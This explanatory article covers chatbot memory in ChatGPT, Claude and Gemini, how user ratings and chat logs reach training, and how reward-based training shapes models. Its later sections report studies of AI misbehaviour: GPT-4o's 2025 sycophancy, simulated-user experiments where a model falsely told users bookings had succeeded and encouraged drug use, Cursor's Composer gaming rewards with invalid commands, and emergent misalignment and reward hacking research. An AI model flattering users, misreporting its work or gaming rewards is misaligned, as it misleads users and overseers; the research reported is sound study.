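Products also leave some things out by design. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that, by default, Claude doesn't store personal information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. If the woman with the leaflet mentioned her bad back and asked Claude to remember it, Claude might not save this. Claude shows a notice only the first time it declines to save something sensitive.

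If the product does save the student's instruction, it may save it too broadly. In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes asking Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats. The fact then appeared in English in her memory summary, so Gemini had stored its own version rather than her words. That was harmless for a fact about cats, but "Use metric units in my lab reports" could be shortened to "Prefers metric units", which drops the limit to lab reports. Indexing the chat avoids this because it keeps the original words, but the instruction is then used only if a search finds it.

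The stored note may contradict another one. Perhaps the student planned a bookshelf last year and the product saved a note that he measures in feet and inches. The two notes are compatible if each records what it applies to, but not if they are shortened to "prefers metric" and "prefers inches". The technology site Thurrott reports that ChatGPT's older saved memories could contradict one another and often went out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a note that someone is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is wrong once that Saturday has passed.

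The newer system updates its notes automatically, which should reduce stale notes but could remove a rule the student still wants. OpenAI warns that information ChatGPT derives from past chats can change as the system revises what is most useful to remember. Notes can also disappear when a company replaces its memory system. After Anthropic moved users to a new version of Claude's memory in August 2026, it let them export their old memory until 9 September and paste back anything they thought was missing.

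A good note helps only if the product retrieves it. ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history only when this seems likely to improve the answer. The student's new request mentions neither units nor lab reports, so the software may not connect it with his instruction. The note may also be stored where the new conversation can't access it. Each project in Claude has its own memory, so a rule the student gave inside his physics project won't be available in an ordinary chat. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, uses Claude's memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the student's own computer.

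Finally, the model may apply the note where it doesn't belong. The student asks for a pancake recipe, the product inserts "Prefers metric units", and he gets grams when he owns only measuring cups. Here the model followed its input, and the mistake happened at the second step, when the note lost its reference to lab reports. But the model could also misapply a well-worded note, or ignore it, as models sometimes ignore instructions within a single conversation.

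Small failure rates at each step add up. If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time when the previous ones had worked, the instruction would get through all five in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). These numbers are made up, but they show why a product can be good at every step and still seem forgetful.

### What users can inspect and delete

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all now keep notes about users and can draw on past chats, but they differ in what they show.

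ChatGPT has two versions of memory. The newer one continually updates a broad summary of the user, and the older one keeps a list of separate saved memories. Some users can switch between them. OpenAI says the summary may omit details, so the student can't assume ChatGPT has stored nothing about a subject just because the summary doesn't mention it. A "Sources" list may also appear below a reply, showing past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to it, but this list may be incomplete too. He can mark a source as not relevant, which is a kind of feedback on the fourth step.

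Claude's memory is a list of topics the user can open, edit or delete one by one. Anthropic says the list contains everything Claude remembers about the user. The company announced this design on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Under the previous design, which some business customers still have, software updated a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Claude now saves topics during the chat, so a change the student makes should be available in his next conversation. On paid plans, he can also ask Claude to search his old chats, and the search is visible in the conversation.

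Gemini got a similar page in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary sorted into categories such as work, relationships and preferences, with a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan, but Keverenge and Ellis found it working on free accounts outside the country. Users without the summary can ask Gemini what it remembers, but Ellis found the answers inconsistent and often incomplete.

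The products differ most in what happens when someone tries to remove a memory:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the notes | Correct the summary, or edit and delete saved memories | Edit or delete each topic | Edit the summary or type a request to change it |
| Deleting a chat | A saved memory from the chat can survive | Notes from the chat survive | Stops Gemini from using that chat to personalise replies, but separately saved instructions stay |
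| Turning memory off | Past chats stay, and can produce new notes if the user turns memory on again | The user either pauses memory or permanently deletes all of it | The user must also delete the chats to remove what they contain |

Deleting a conversation with Claude used to also remove what the summary had taken from it. Now the notes remain until the user deletes them separately, so someone who still relies on the old rule will leave notes behind without knowing it.

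With ChatGPT, a deleted note can come back. If the student deletes his summary and turns memory off, his chats are still there, and turning memory on again may produce a new note from the same sentence. This may explain some cases where chatbots have brought back memories that users thought they had deleted. Claude, by contrast, doesn't later add conversations that took place while memory was paused.

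Gemini can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so the same fact may exist in both a chat and an app. Google says that users who want Gemini to stop using something it found in an app should delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. Doing only one of these leaves a copy that Gemini can find. Even if the user corrects the original email, Gemini's replies may not change for days.

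Ellis tested deletion by typing "Remove the fact that I have two cats" and then asking Gemini how many cats she had. Gemini could no longer answer, but it still had a record that she had changed her memory summary about cats. This was one test by one person, so we can't tell how often deletion works this well. But it does show that removing a fact may leave a record of the removal, which could matter if the fact were sensitive, such as a pregnancy.

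### Writing the rule yourself

The student can avoid the first two steps by writing a standing instruction in the product's settings. OpenAI calls these custom instructions and describes them as direct guidance on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Gemini has a similar setting called "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps these instructions until the user deletes them, but by default deletes chats in the user's activity after 18 months.

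The student can read a standing instruction in full, and software won't shorten it to "Prefers metric units". The instruction is also likely to be included in many conversations that have nothing to do with physics, so he should keep the words "in my lab reports". A saved memory is a reasonable second choice. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories over chat history for anything the user wants ChatGPT to always keep in mind.

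Programmers who use coding agents usually put such rules in a text file stored with the code. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read one called AGENTS.md. Programmers can read the whole file, check who changed it and delete lines they no longer want. Unlike a personal memory, a rule in a shared file reaches every colleague's agent that loads the file. A supervisor who wants all her agents to leave the payment files alone would do better to write the rule there than to tell one agent in a chat. But agents on other projects won't see the rule, and an agent that does see it can still break it.

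Project memories are somewhere in between. They limit a note to one body of work, so the student's metric rule would stay out of his recipes if he kept physics in its own project. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* wanted to be able to edit, delete and categorise their memories, mainly to protect their privacy. Categorising them would also help with instructions that apply to only one kind of task.

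### How often memory works

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory carries useful facts into later chats, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. The student's instruction depends mostly on following preferences, since a model could correctly answer "Which units do you use in lab reports?" and still write the next report in inches.

In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 system, according to *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context*. Failures fell by almost half, from about one in three to about one in six. A user who tells ChatGPT something and expects it to remember next month is right more often than a year ago.

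The 82.8% score measures how well ChatGPT recalls facts, not how often it follows a user's corrections. The score also depends on which facts the testers chose and how they asked about them. "I have a daughter called Ana" is easier to select and retrieve than a rule about one kind of document. Tests of whether a model follows a preference also need requests where the preference doesn't apply. Otherwise, a model that always used metric units would get a perfect score, even if the user wanted them only in some cases.

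The student will find it hard to run such a test himself. Physics reports usually use metric units, so the assistant may give him centimetres without using memory, and he may wrongly conclude that it remembered. He would learn more from an unusual rule, such as giving all lengths in millimetres. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can use existing memories, so it works as a comparison without memory only if he selects "Unpersonalized" before it starts.

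### Side effects of a profile

Memory can change replies in ways the user didn't ask for. ChatGPT may use it to write more specific web searches, for example by adding someone's dietary preferences when looking for a restaurant. This is convenient, but it means memory can affect which information the model finds as well as how it presents it. If the woman's notes included her doubts about a treatment for back pain, they could in principle influence a search about that treatment, and she would see only the answer.

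Claude leaves sensitive information out of memory unless the user opts in, and does not save some details, such as immigration status, even on request. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise replies when memory is on. Some Claude users therefore have to repeat themselves, while Gemini could bring up a health problem when the user was asking about something else.

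A profile might also make an assistant more likely to agree with the user. Some of the models in Huang and Zhang's experiments often changed a moral verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion. A saved note about that opinion would also reach the model as text in its context. If the note had a similar effect, a man who once complained to the assistant about his brother might months later get a more sympathetic answer about a family argument, and take it as an independent view.

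That is a reason to test the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Huang and Zhang didn't study memory, and a note in the background may sway a model much less than a direct objection. A good test would ask the same model the same question many times, with and without the user's notes. Gemini users can run a simple version by choosing "Try without personalization" to regenerate a personalised reply. One comparison is weak evidence, but a complete change of advice would be a reason to look at the notes.

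### Learning without new weights

People who know how language models work often say that a chatbot "does not learn from you", which is right about the weights but can be wrong about the product. Once the student's note exists, his assistant may answer him differently than it would answer a stranger, even months later. If he calls this learning, he is quite accurately describing what he sees. Lin makes the more general point that developers can build very different systems around the same model, and a model with a year of someone's notes is a different system from the same model without them.

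The student is mistaken only if he expects Claude to have learned as a human tutor would. A tutor who knew he wanted metric units would still know it in another room, but Claude may not have the rule outside the project where he gave it. The tutor also couldn't forget it on request, whereas deleting the student's note could remove the whole effect if no other copy remains.

Memory also matters to overseers, because evaluating a model on its own doesn't cover what it will do with each employee's notes. Two employees can ask the same model the same question and get different answers. If one of them gets bad advice from ChatGPT and sends a reviewer a shared link to the conversation, the reviewer can't see from the link which notes contributed, because shared links leave out memory sources. On business accounts, Anthropic logs when an owner turns Claude's memory on or off, but not when individual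 members edit their memories. A reviewer could export the current notes, but if the employee has since corrected the one behind the bad advice, the export may not show the original version.

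## When do ratings and chat logs change the model itself?

Ratings and chat logs change a model's weights only if its developer trains a new version on them. Suppose the woman with the leaflet presses thumbs-down on the draft that cited the supplement seller's website. The click changes nothing about the model she is using. It adds a record to the provider's data, and the record typically has to get through six steps before it can influence anyone's replies:

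1. The provider stores her rating together with the conversation.
2. The provider checks that its policy and her settings allow training on the record, and filters out things like personal details.
3. The developer pools it with other people's ratings and other training data.
4. The developer uses the pool to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers.
5. The developer trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.
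6. The developer tests the new version and releases it if the results are good enough.

Her record can drop out at any step, and she probably won't find out whether it did. The process can also be slow. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so a rating could have waited weeks or months even if OpenAI used it in the next update.

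A chat can also influence training even if the user doesn't rate it. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge the replies and suggest better ones, and uses their work to improve its models. If a reviewer read the woman's chat and rewrote the draft with a medical journal instead of the website, Google would learn much more than from a thumbs-down.

### What the companies may train on

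The three big providers have similar policies for their consumer products, with one feature that many users probably don't expect:

| | Ordinary chats | Chats the user rates after opting out of training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on them if the user's settings allow it | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
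| Gemini | Google may train on them while "Keep Activity" is on | Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats and may train on them |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the second mostly from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. In all three products, if a user has opted out, a typed "that's wrong" normally stays out of training, but pressing thumbs-down on the same reply lets the company use the surrounding conversation. With Gemini, this can include uploaded files and material from connected apps.

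Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Until autumn 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, says users now have to opt out, although Anthropic describes this as a choice to allow training. Before using a rated conversation, Anthropic removes the user's ID, and it doesn't combine that conversation with her other chats. Claude therefore can't learn her tastes from an accumulated record of her ratings.

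Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' data by default, but Anthropic may train on a conversation if an employee rates it with the thumbs buttons. An employee who marks bad answers could be sharing confidential work without realising it.

All these policies describe what the companies may do. They don't tell a user whether a particular conversation was ever in a training set.

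### Who presses the buttons

Ratings come only from people who bother to give them. *Constraining Participation* describes a May 2023 survey of 526 people about ChatGPT. Most had used its feedback features. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and over a quarter had some formal education or training in AI or data science. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons.

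*Constraining Participation* recruited partly through AI forums and the researchers' own social media accounts, so these figures may exaggerate how young and technical the raters were. The figures also date from ChatGPT's first months. But some imbalance is likely in any voluntary system, because daily users have more chances to rate a product and are more likely to know how. Among the 78 respondents who hadn't used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them.

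People who wrote comments rarely learned what happened to their feedback. Only 11% of the 152 people who had written one reported any follow-up from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reason for writing.

### Turning choices into scores

Companies get most of their cleaner data by showing someone two answers to the same request and asking which is better. A reward model usually learns from these choices through a simple formula:

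P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives to the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A is one point ahead, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers nobody has read, which is necessary because the language model writes far more answers during training than people could rate.

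The formula uses very little of what a rater knows. Suppose 100 people compare two leaflets on back pain, and 60 choose the one that recommends exercise over the one that recommends supplements. The scores that fit this best are about 0.4 apart. The gap would be the same whether the 60 were physiotherapists who had spotted a dangerous claim or all 100 had hardly any preference and were half guessing. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, reason or purpose, so a vote from someone testing the system or voting for fun has the same influence as one from someone who wants better leaflets.

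Companies can keep some of this information. By May 2024, ChatGPT was asking people who pressed thumbs-down to pick a category of problem. Developers can also train separate reward models for accuracy and safety, or give more weight to ratings from people with relevant expertise.

A thumbs-down fits the formula badly because it rates one answer without showing what would have been better. ChatGPT sometimes avoids this problem by showing users two replies and asking them to choose. For single ratings, developers can use methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to write answers like those marked good and less likely to write ones like those marked bad. KTO doesn't need paired answers or a separate reward model.

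User ratings can still be valuable. OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 using reports of false statements from ChatGPT users, along with comparisons labelled for the purpose. GPT-4 made up facts less often than its predecessor.

### How flattery can win

A developer normally combines several scores during training, and the balance between them matters a great deal. Take an invented example with two possible answers to a man who wants an opinion on his business plan:

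| | Quality | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If user ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight and quality carries the rest, the combined scores are:

candid: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.6 − 0.2*w*

flattering: 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.7 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.2*w*

The two scores are equal when *w* is 25%. At 20%, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.54. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Nobody's opinion of either answer has changed; the developer has only raised the weight by ten percentage points, possibly for a good reason unrelated to flattery.

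Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

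OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. The second, on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs data, along with other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

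OpenAI called this an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but we can't tell how much because OpenAI didn't publish the weights or an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that the company had not added a reward of this kind before. He thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". That seems too broad as advice for every developer, because reports of factual errors were useful for GPT-4. But a thumbs-up for a pleasant conversation is much weaker evidence of quality than a report of a false statement.

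Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, which looked good but didn't measure sycophancy. It had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn more of them will tend to do well, so this result was weaker evidence than it looked. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

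Many of the mistaken beliefs in earlier interviews exaggerated what one person's feedback can do. People who pressed thumbs-up on flattering replies may have underestimated it. Someone who enjoyed hearing that his business plan was brilliant probably thought he was rating only that reply, but his click, pooled with many others, may have helped set the default manner of an assistant that 500 million people were using each week. This is a guess about what the raters believed, since nobody seems to have asked them.

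OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block a release over bad behaviour even if user trials looked good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help when people come to regret having been flattered, but not when they never find out that the advice they got was bad.

### A warning from simulated users

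Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that training on user ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on these ratings using KTO, collected new ratings of the updated model, and repeated the process.

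In one set of conversations, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded. In another set, users talked about problems such as drug use and rated the assistant highly if it encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

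Most real users wouldn't reward a model for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also trained a model on simulated users, only a few of whom did. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone who checked only the average rating, or a few random conversations, could easily miss this.

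The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. When they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but discouraged people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training data, even when it made up 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the drug conversations. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

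These users were artificial, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often real ratings would have such effects. The 2% were also easy to pick out because their descriptions marked them as gullible or dependent, although the researchers report that the result didn't depend on that cue. A real assistant with a year of saved notes about a user might have many other cues. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

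The experiments and the GPT-4o episode support each other fairly well. The experiments isolate ratings as the cause, but they use simulated people. The GPT-4o update involved real people, but it changed several things at once, which makes it harder to tell how much the ratings contributed.

### Corrections as training data

Ratings give a developer little information about what was wrong, so the developer might prefer to learn from what people type. "Never use that source again" includes a reason to reject the draft and a hint about how to improve it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such messages make good training data, using conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models.

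Liu and colleagues first labelled every message after the opening request in 109 conversations. More than half of users' messages in the later parts of these conversations contained feedback. Fewer than 4% of ChatGPT conversations were found to contain any, but Liu and colleagues looked only at conversations with several messages, and they counted rephrasing a request or asking for missing details as feedback. By that definition, people often give feedback without thinking of it as feedback.

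A company would need software to find the messages that contain feedback among millions of chats. The researchers tried GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which found only 36% of these messages. Of the messages it flagged, 39% contained no feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones, and the researchers found that people often praised a model for doing something it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would also reward it for complying with requests it should refuse.

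Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o mini write two sets of new replies to replace ones that users had complained about, one set after reading the complaints and the other without seeing them. They then trained two small open models on each set, using data from both collections, which gave four comparisons. On a test of 80 short, two-part questions, the replies informed by complaints produced better models in three of the four. On a test of longer and harder requests, they produced worse models in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

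The researchers suggest that the harder requests already spelled out what the user wanted, and that the training had taught the models to guess at unstated wishes instead. Suppose a hundred people ask for a leaflet on back pain and one of them complains that hers is too long. Her correction is right for her own chat, and without training its effect would end there. But a model trained to give her a short leaflet straight away may start giving short leaflets to the other 99, who were happy with the length.

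These were small models, and a company with better software and far more data could probably do better. But the results are a reason to doubt that sincere corrections automatically make a model better for everyone.

### Retraining within hours

Cursor's coding tools turn feedback into new weights much faster. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit as she types. She presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets many of these judgements from people who are just trying to write code.

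Cursor gives a simplified version of how it rewards the model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. Releasing an updated model and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The version that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

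This is a good use of quick feedback, because whether the programmer will accept the suggestion is close to what Cursor wants to know. But she may accept code with a hidden fault, and the model would get the same reward for it.

Cursor retrains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, about every five hours. Composer's tasks are harder, and it has learned more ways to earn rewards without doing them. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A programmer could easily have taken these questions as a sign of conscientiousness. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

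Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people with work to finish notice when a model isn't helping. This is plausible for programming, where a bad edit may break something the same day. It is less convincing for advice, since the people who first tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it.

Even at this speed, Cursor pools its users' responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also describe training on data from many people, and they personalise individual accounts through memory and saved instructions. Their training policies don't describe giving each user separate weights or updating the weights during a chat, though some other assistant might do so.

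A developer could give each user a personal version of the model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and loading it whenever that person opened a chat. The two people in the 2023 interviews who thought they were training their own ChatGPT would then be right. Williams and colleagues expect that manipulation would get worse in such a system, because the model could adapt to one person's weaknesses without also having to work for other users.

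## What does a model learn when its developers reward or penalise it?

A person who presses thumbs-down usually means something like "this source is unreliable" or "your last draft was better". Training turns her judgement into a number, and whether the model learns what she meant depends on how the training method uses that number. Researchers were studying this with robots and simulated pets before chat assistants existed.

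### Training a virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from praise and treats down to scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 50 to −50.

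The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. On its third and last trip, every dog avoided the green squares but took a longer route than it needed to. On the first two trips, some people had watched a "bad" dog walk straight through the green squares, some an "alright" dog take that same longer route, and others a "good" dog take the best route.

On the first step of the third trip, all the trainers were therefore judging the same move. Those with the bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, those with the alright dog −18.3 and those with the good dog −10.8. Scores varied widely within each group, but the difference between the bad dog's trainers and the others is too large to be explained by chance. On average, people praised the step if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

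A human pupil can usually work out what a teacher's praise means. A piano student who hears "Good!" after a clumsy performance knows her teacher has heard her play worse, so she can take it to mean that she has improved. Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil titled their 2019 paper *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. On this view, as *The cultural evolution of teaching* explains, teaching works because teacher and pupil each try to work out what the other is thinking.

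A single penalty can also mean more than one thing. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated agent to bake a cake, and noticed that a penalty might mean "that was a bad move" or "now put it right". According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, they changed the agent to respond to a penalty by doing the opposite of its last action, and it then learned the task with fewer failures and fewer attempts. The researchers worked out what trainers meant and built that into the software, since the agent couldn't have inferred it from a numerical penalty.

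### Taking praise literally

The simplest reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose the learner is a dog, and its trainer gives it −10 points for stepping onto a green square and 20 for stepping off. The dog gains 10 points each time it steps on and off, and it can keep doing this until it reaches a yellow square, where it stops earning. The trainer meant the 20 points as "that's better", but the dog has learned to misbehave so that it can be rewarded for improving. MacGlashan and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, and say that earlier research often ran into it.

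People don't easily adapt to simple reinforcement learners. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes an experiment in which people failed to teach them to follow a path across a grid of nine squares. The paper also cites evidence that people teach simple concepts to other people almost as well as possible, so they probably didn't fail because they lacked general teaching skill.

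Mild praise can make a learner worse. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot and an older training method called TAMER, which estimates how much reward a person will give for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the robot's estimate for staying still, so that estimate dropped below the one for moving.

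The researchers' own method, COACH, treats feedback as a comparison with how the learner usually behaves, so any praise makes an action more likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers, so an ordinary user might have done worse. Still, a machine can learn from the way people naturally teach if someone designs its training method for that kind of teaching.

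### One penalised answer

Developers often train language models with methods that build on the same comparison. After the model writes an answer and the answer gets a score, the basic update, called a policy gradient, is:

change in weights = *α* × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log P(answer)

Here *r* is the reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same request. The learning rate, *α*, is small and sets the size of the step. P(answer) is the probability that the model gives this answer to this request, and the gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The update makes the answer more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Without the logarithm, common answers would get extra weight just because the model writes them more often.

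The baseline works similarly to the dog trainers' method. Training encourages an answer that scores 0.5 while the model usually scores 0.3, but discourages the same answer once the model usually scores 0.7.

A simple example shows how little one penalty does. A model can write only two leaflets on back pain, one citing the supplement seller's website and one citing a medical journal. Each leaflet has one weight, and the chance of the website leaflet is sigmoid(*w*_website − *w*_journal), the same curve that reward models use. The weights start equal, so the chance is 50%. The website leaflet scores 0.2 and the journal leaflet 0.8, so the baseline is 0.5.

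The model happens to write the website leaflet, so *r* − *b* is −0.3. The gradient for the website's weight is 1 − P, or 0.5, and for the journal's weight it is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the website's weight falls by 0.015 and the journal's rises by 0.015. The chance of the website leaflet drops from 50% to about 49.3%. The model has become slightly less likely to write one leaflet, whereas a colleague who heard "never use that source again" would have learned a rule.

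A real leaflet is hundreds of tokens long, so the logarithm of its probability is a sum with one term for each token:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

The update multiplies every term by the same −0.3. If the leaflet has 400 tokens and the citation takes up 15 of them, the penalty also pushes against the other 385, including sound advice about exercise. The −0.3 also doesn't show why the leaflet was penalised, since a rude or overlong leaflet could have received the same score.

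Scoring many leaflets resolves some of this. If the exercise advice appears in good and bad leaflets alike, the pushes for and against it roughly cancel out, while the pushes against the website add up. But the pushes also add up against anything else the penalised leaflets have in common. If most of them are chatty, the model may become less chatty. A developer can score parts of an answer separately, which helps locate the problem but doesn't explain it.

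The example also gives each leaflet its own weight, whereas in a real model the same weights help to produce leaflets, computer code and relationship advice. Lin points out that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge rather than adding a removable filter. Training on one subject can therefore change answers about another.

### From insecure code to bad advice

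In the best-known example of this, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. This kind of fine-tuning works roughly like the update above with a fixed reward for every training example. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in answer to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers and users don't want, especially harmful or deceptive ones.

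A year later, some of the same researchers reported in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) that the GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

In the original experiment, Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. The code was identical in both versions, so the difference must have come from the requests.

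Harmless training examples can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers, whereas training on popular tastes didn't have this effect.

Emergent misalignment also shows up much more on some questions than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So the outcome depends partly on what the model was like before it was trained on bad examples.

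### Permission to cheat

Betley's team chose the bad examples deliberately, but a developer can also reward bad behaviour by accident. This happens in reward hacking, when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Cursor's Composer did this when it issued invalid commands to avoid penalties. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in a realistic version of the company's reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways.

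One remedy was to tell the model during training that the hack was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. The aim was to change what else the model learned from hacking, not to stop the hacking itself.

Ordinary safety training gave a more misleading result. After Anthropic trained the misaligned models on human preferences in chat-like conversations, they behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where they worked as agents. Penalising a visible sign of misconduct can remove that sign without stopping the misconduct.

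Tan and colleagues, who call the permission technique inoculation prompting, tested it on a simpler problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out of the test, the model mostly answered in English but often still used capitals.

Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described a coding assistant in similar words, but didn't mention any fault in its code, didn't help, so the wording has to describe the unwanted behaviour.

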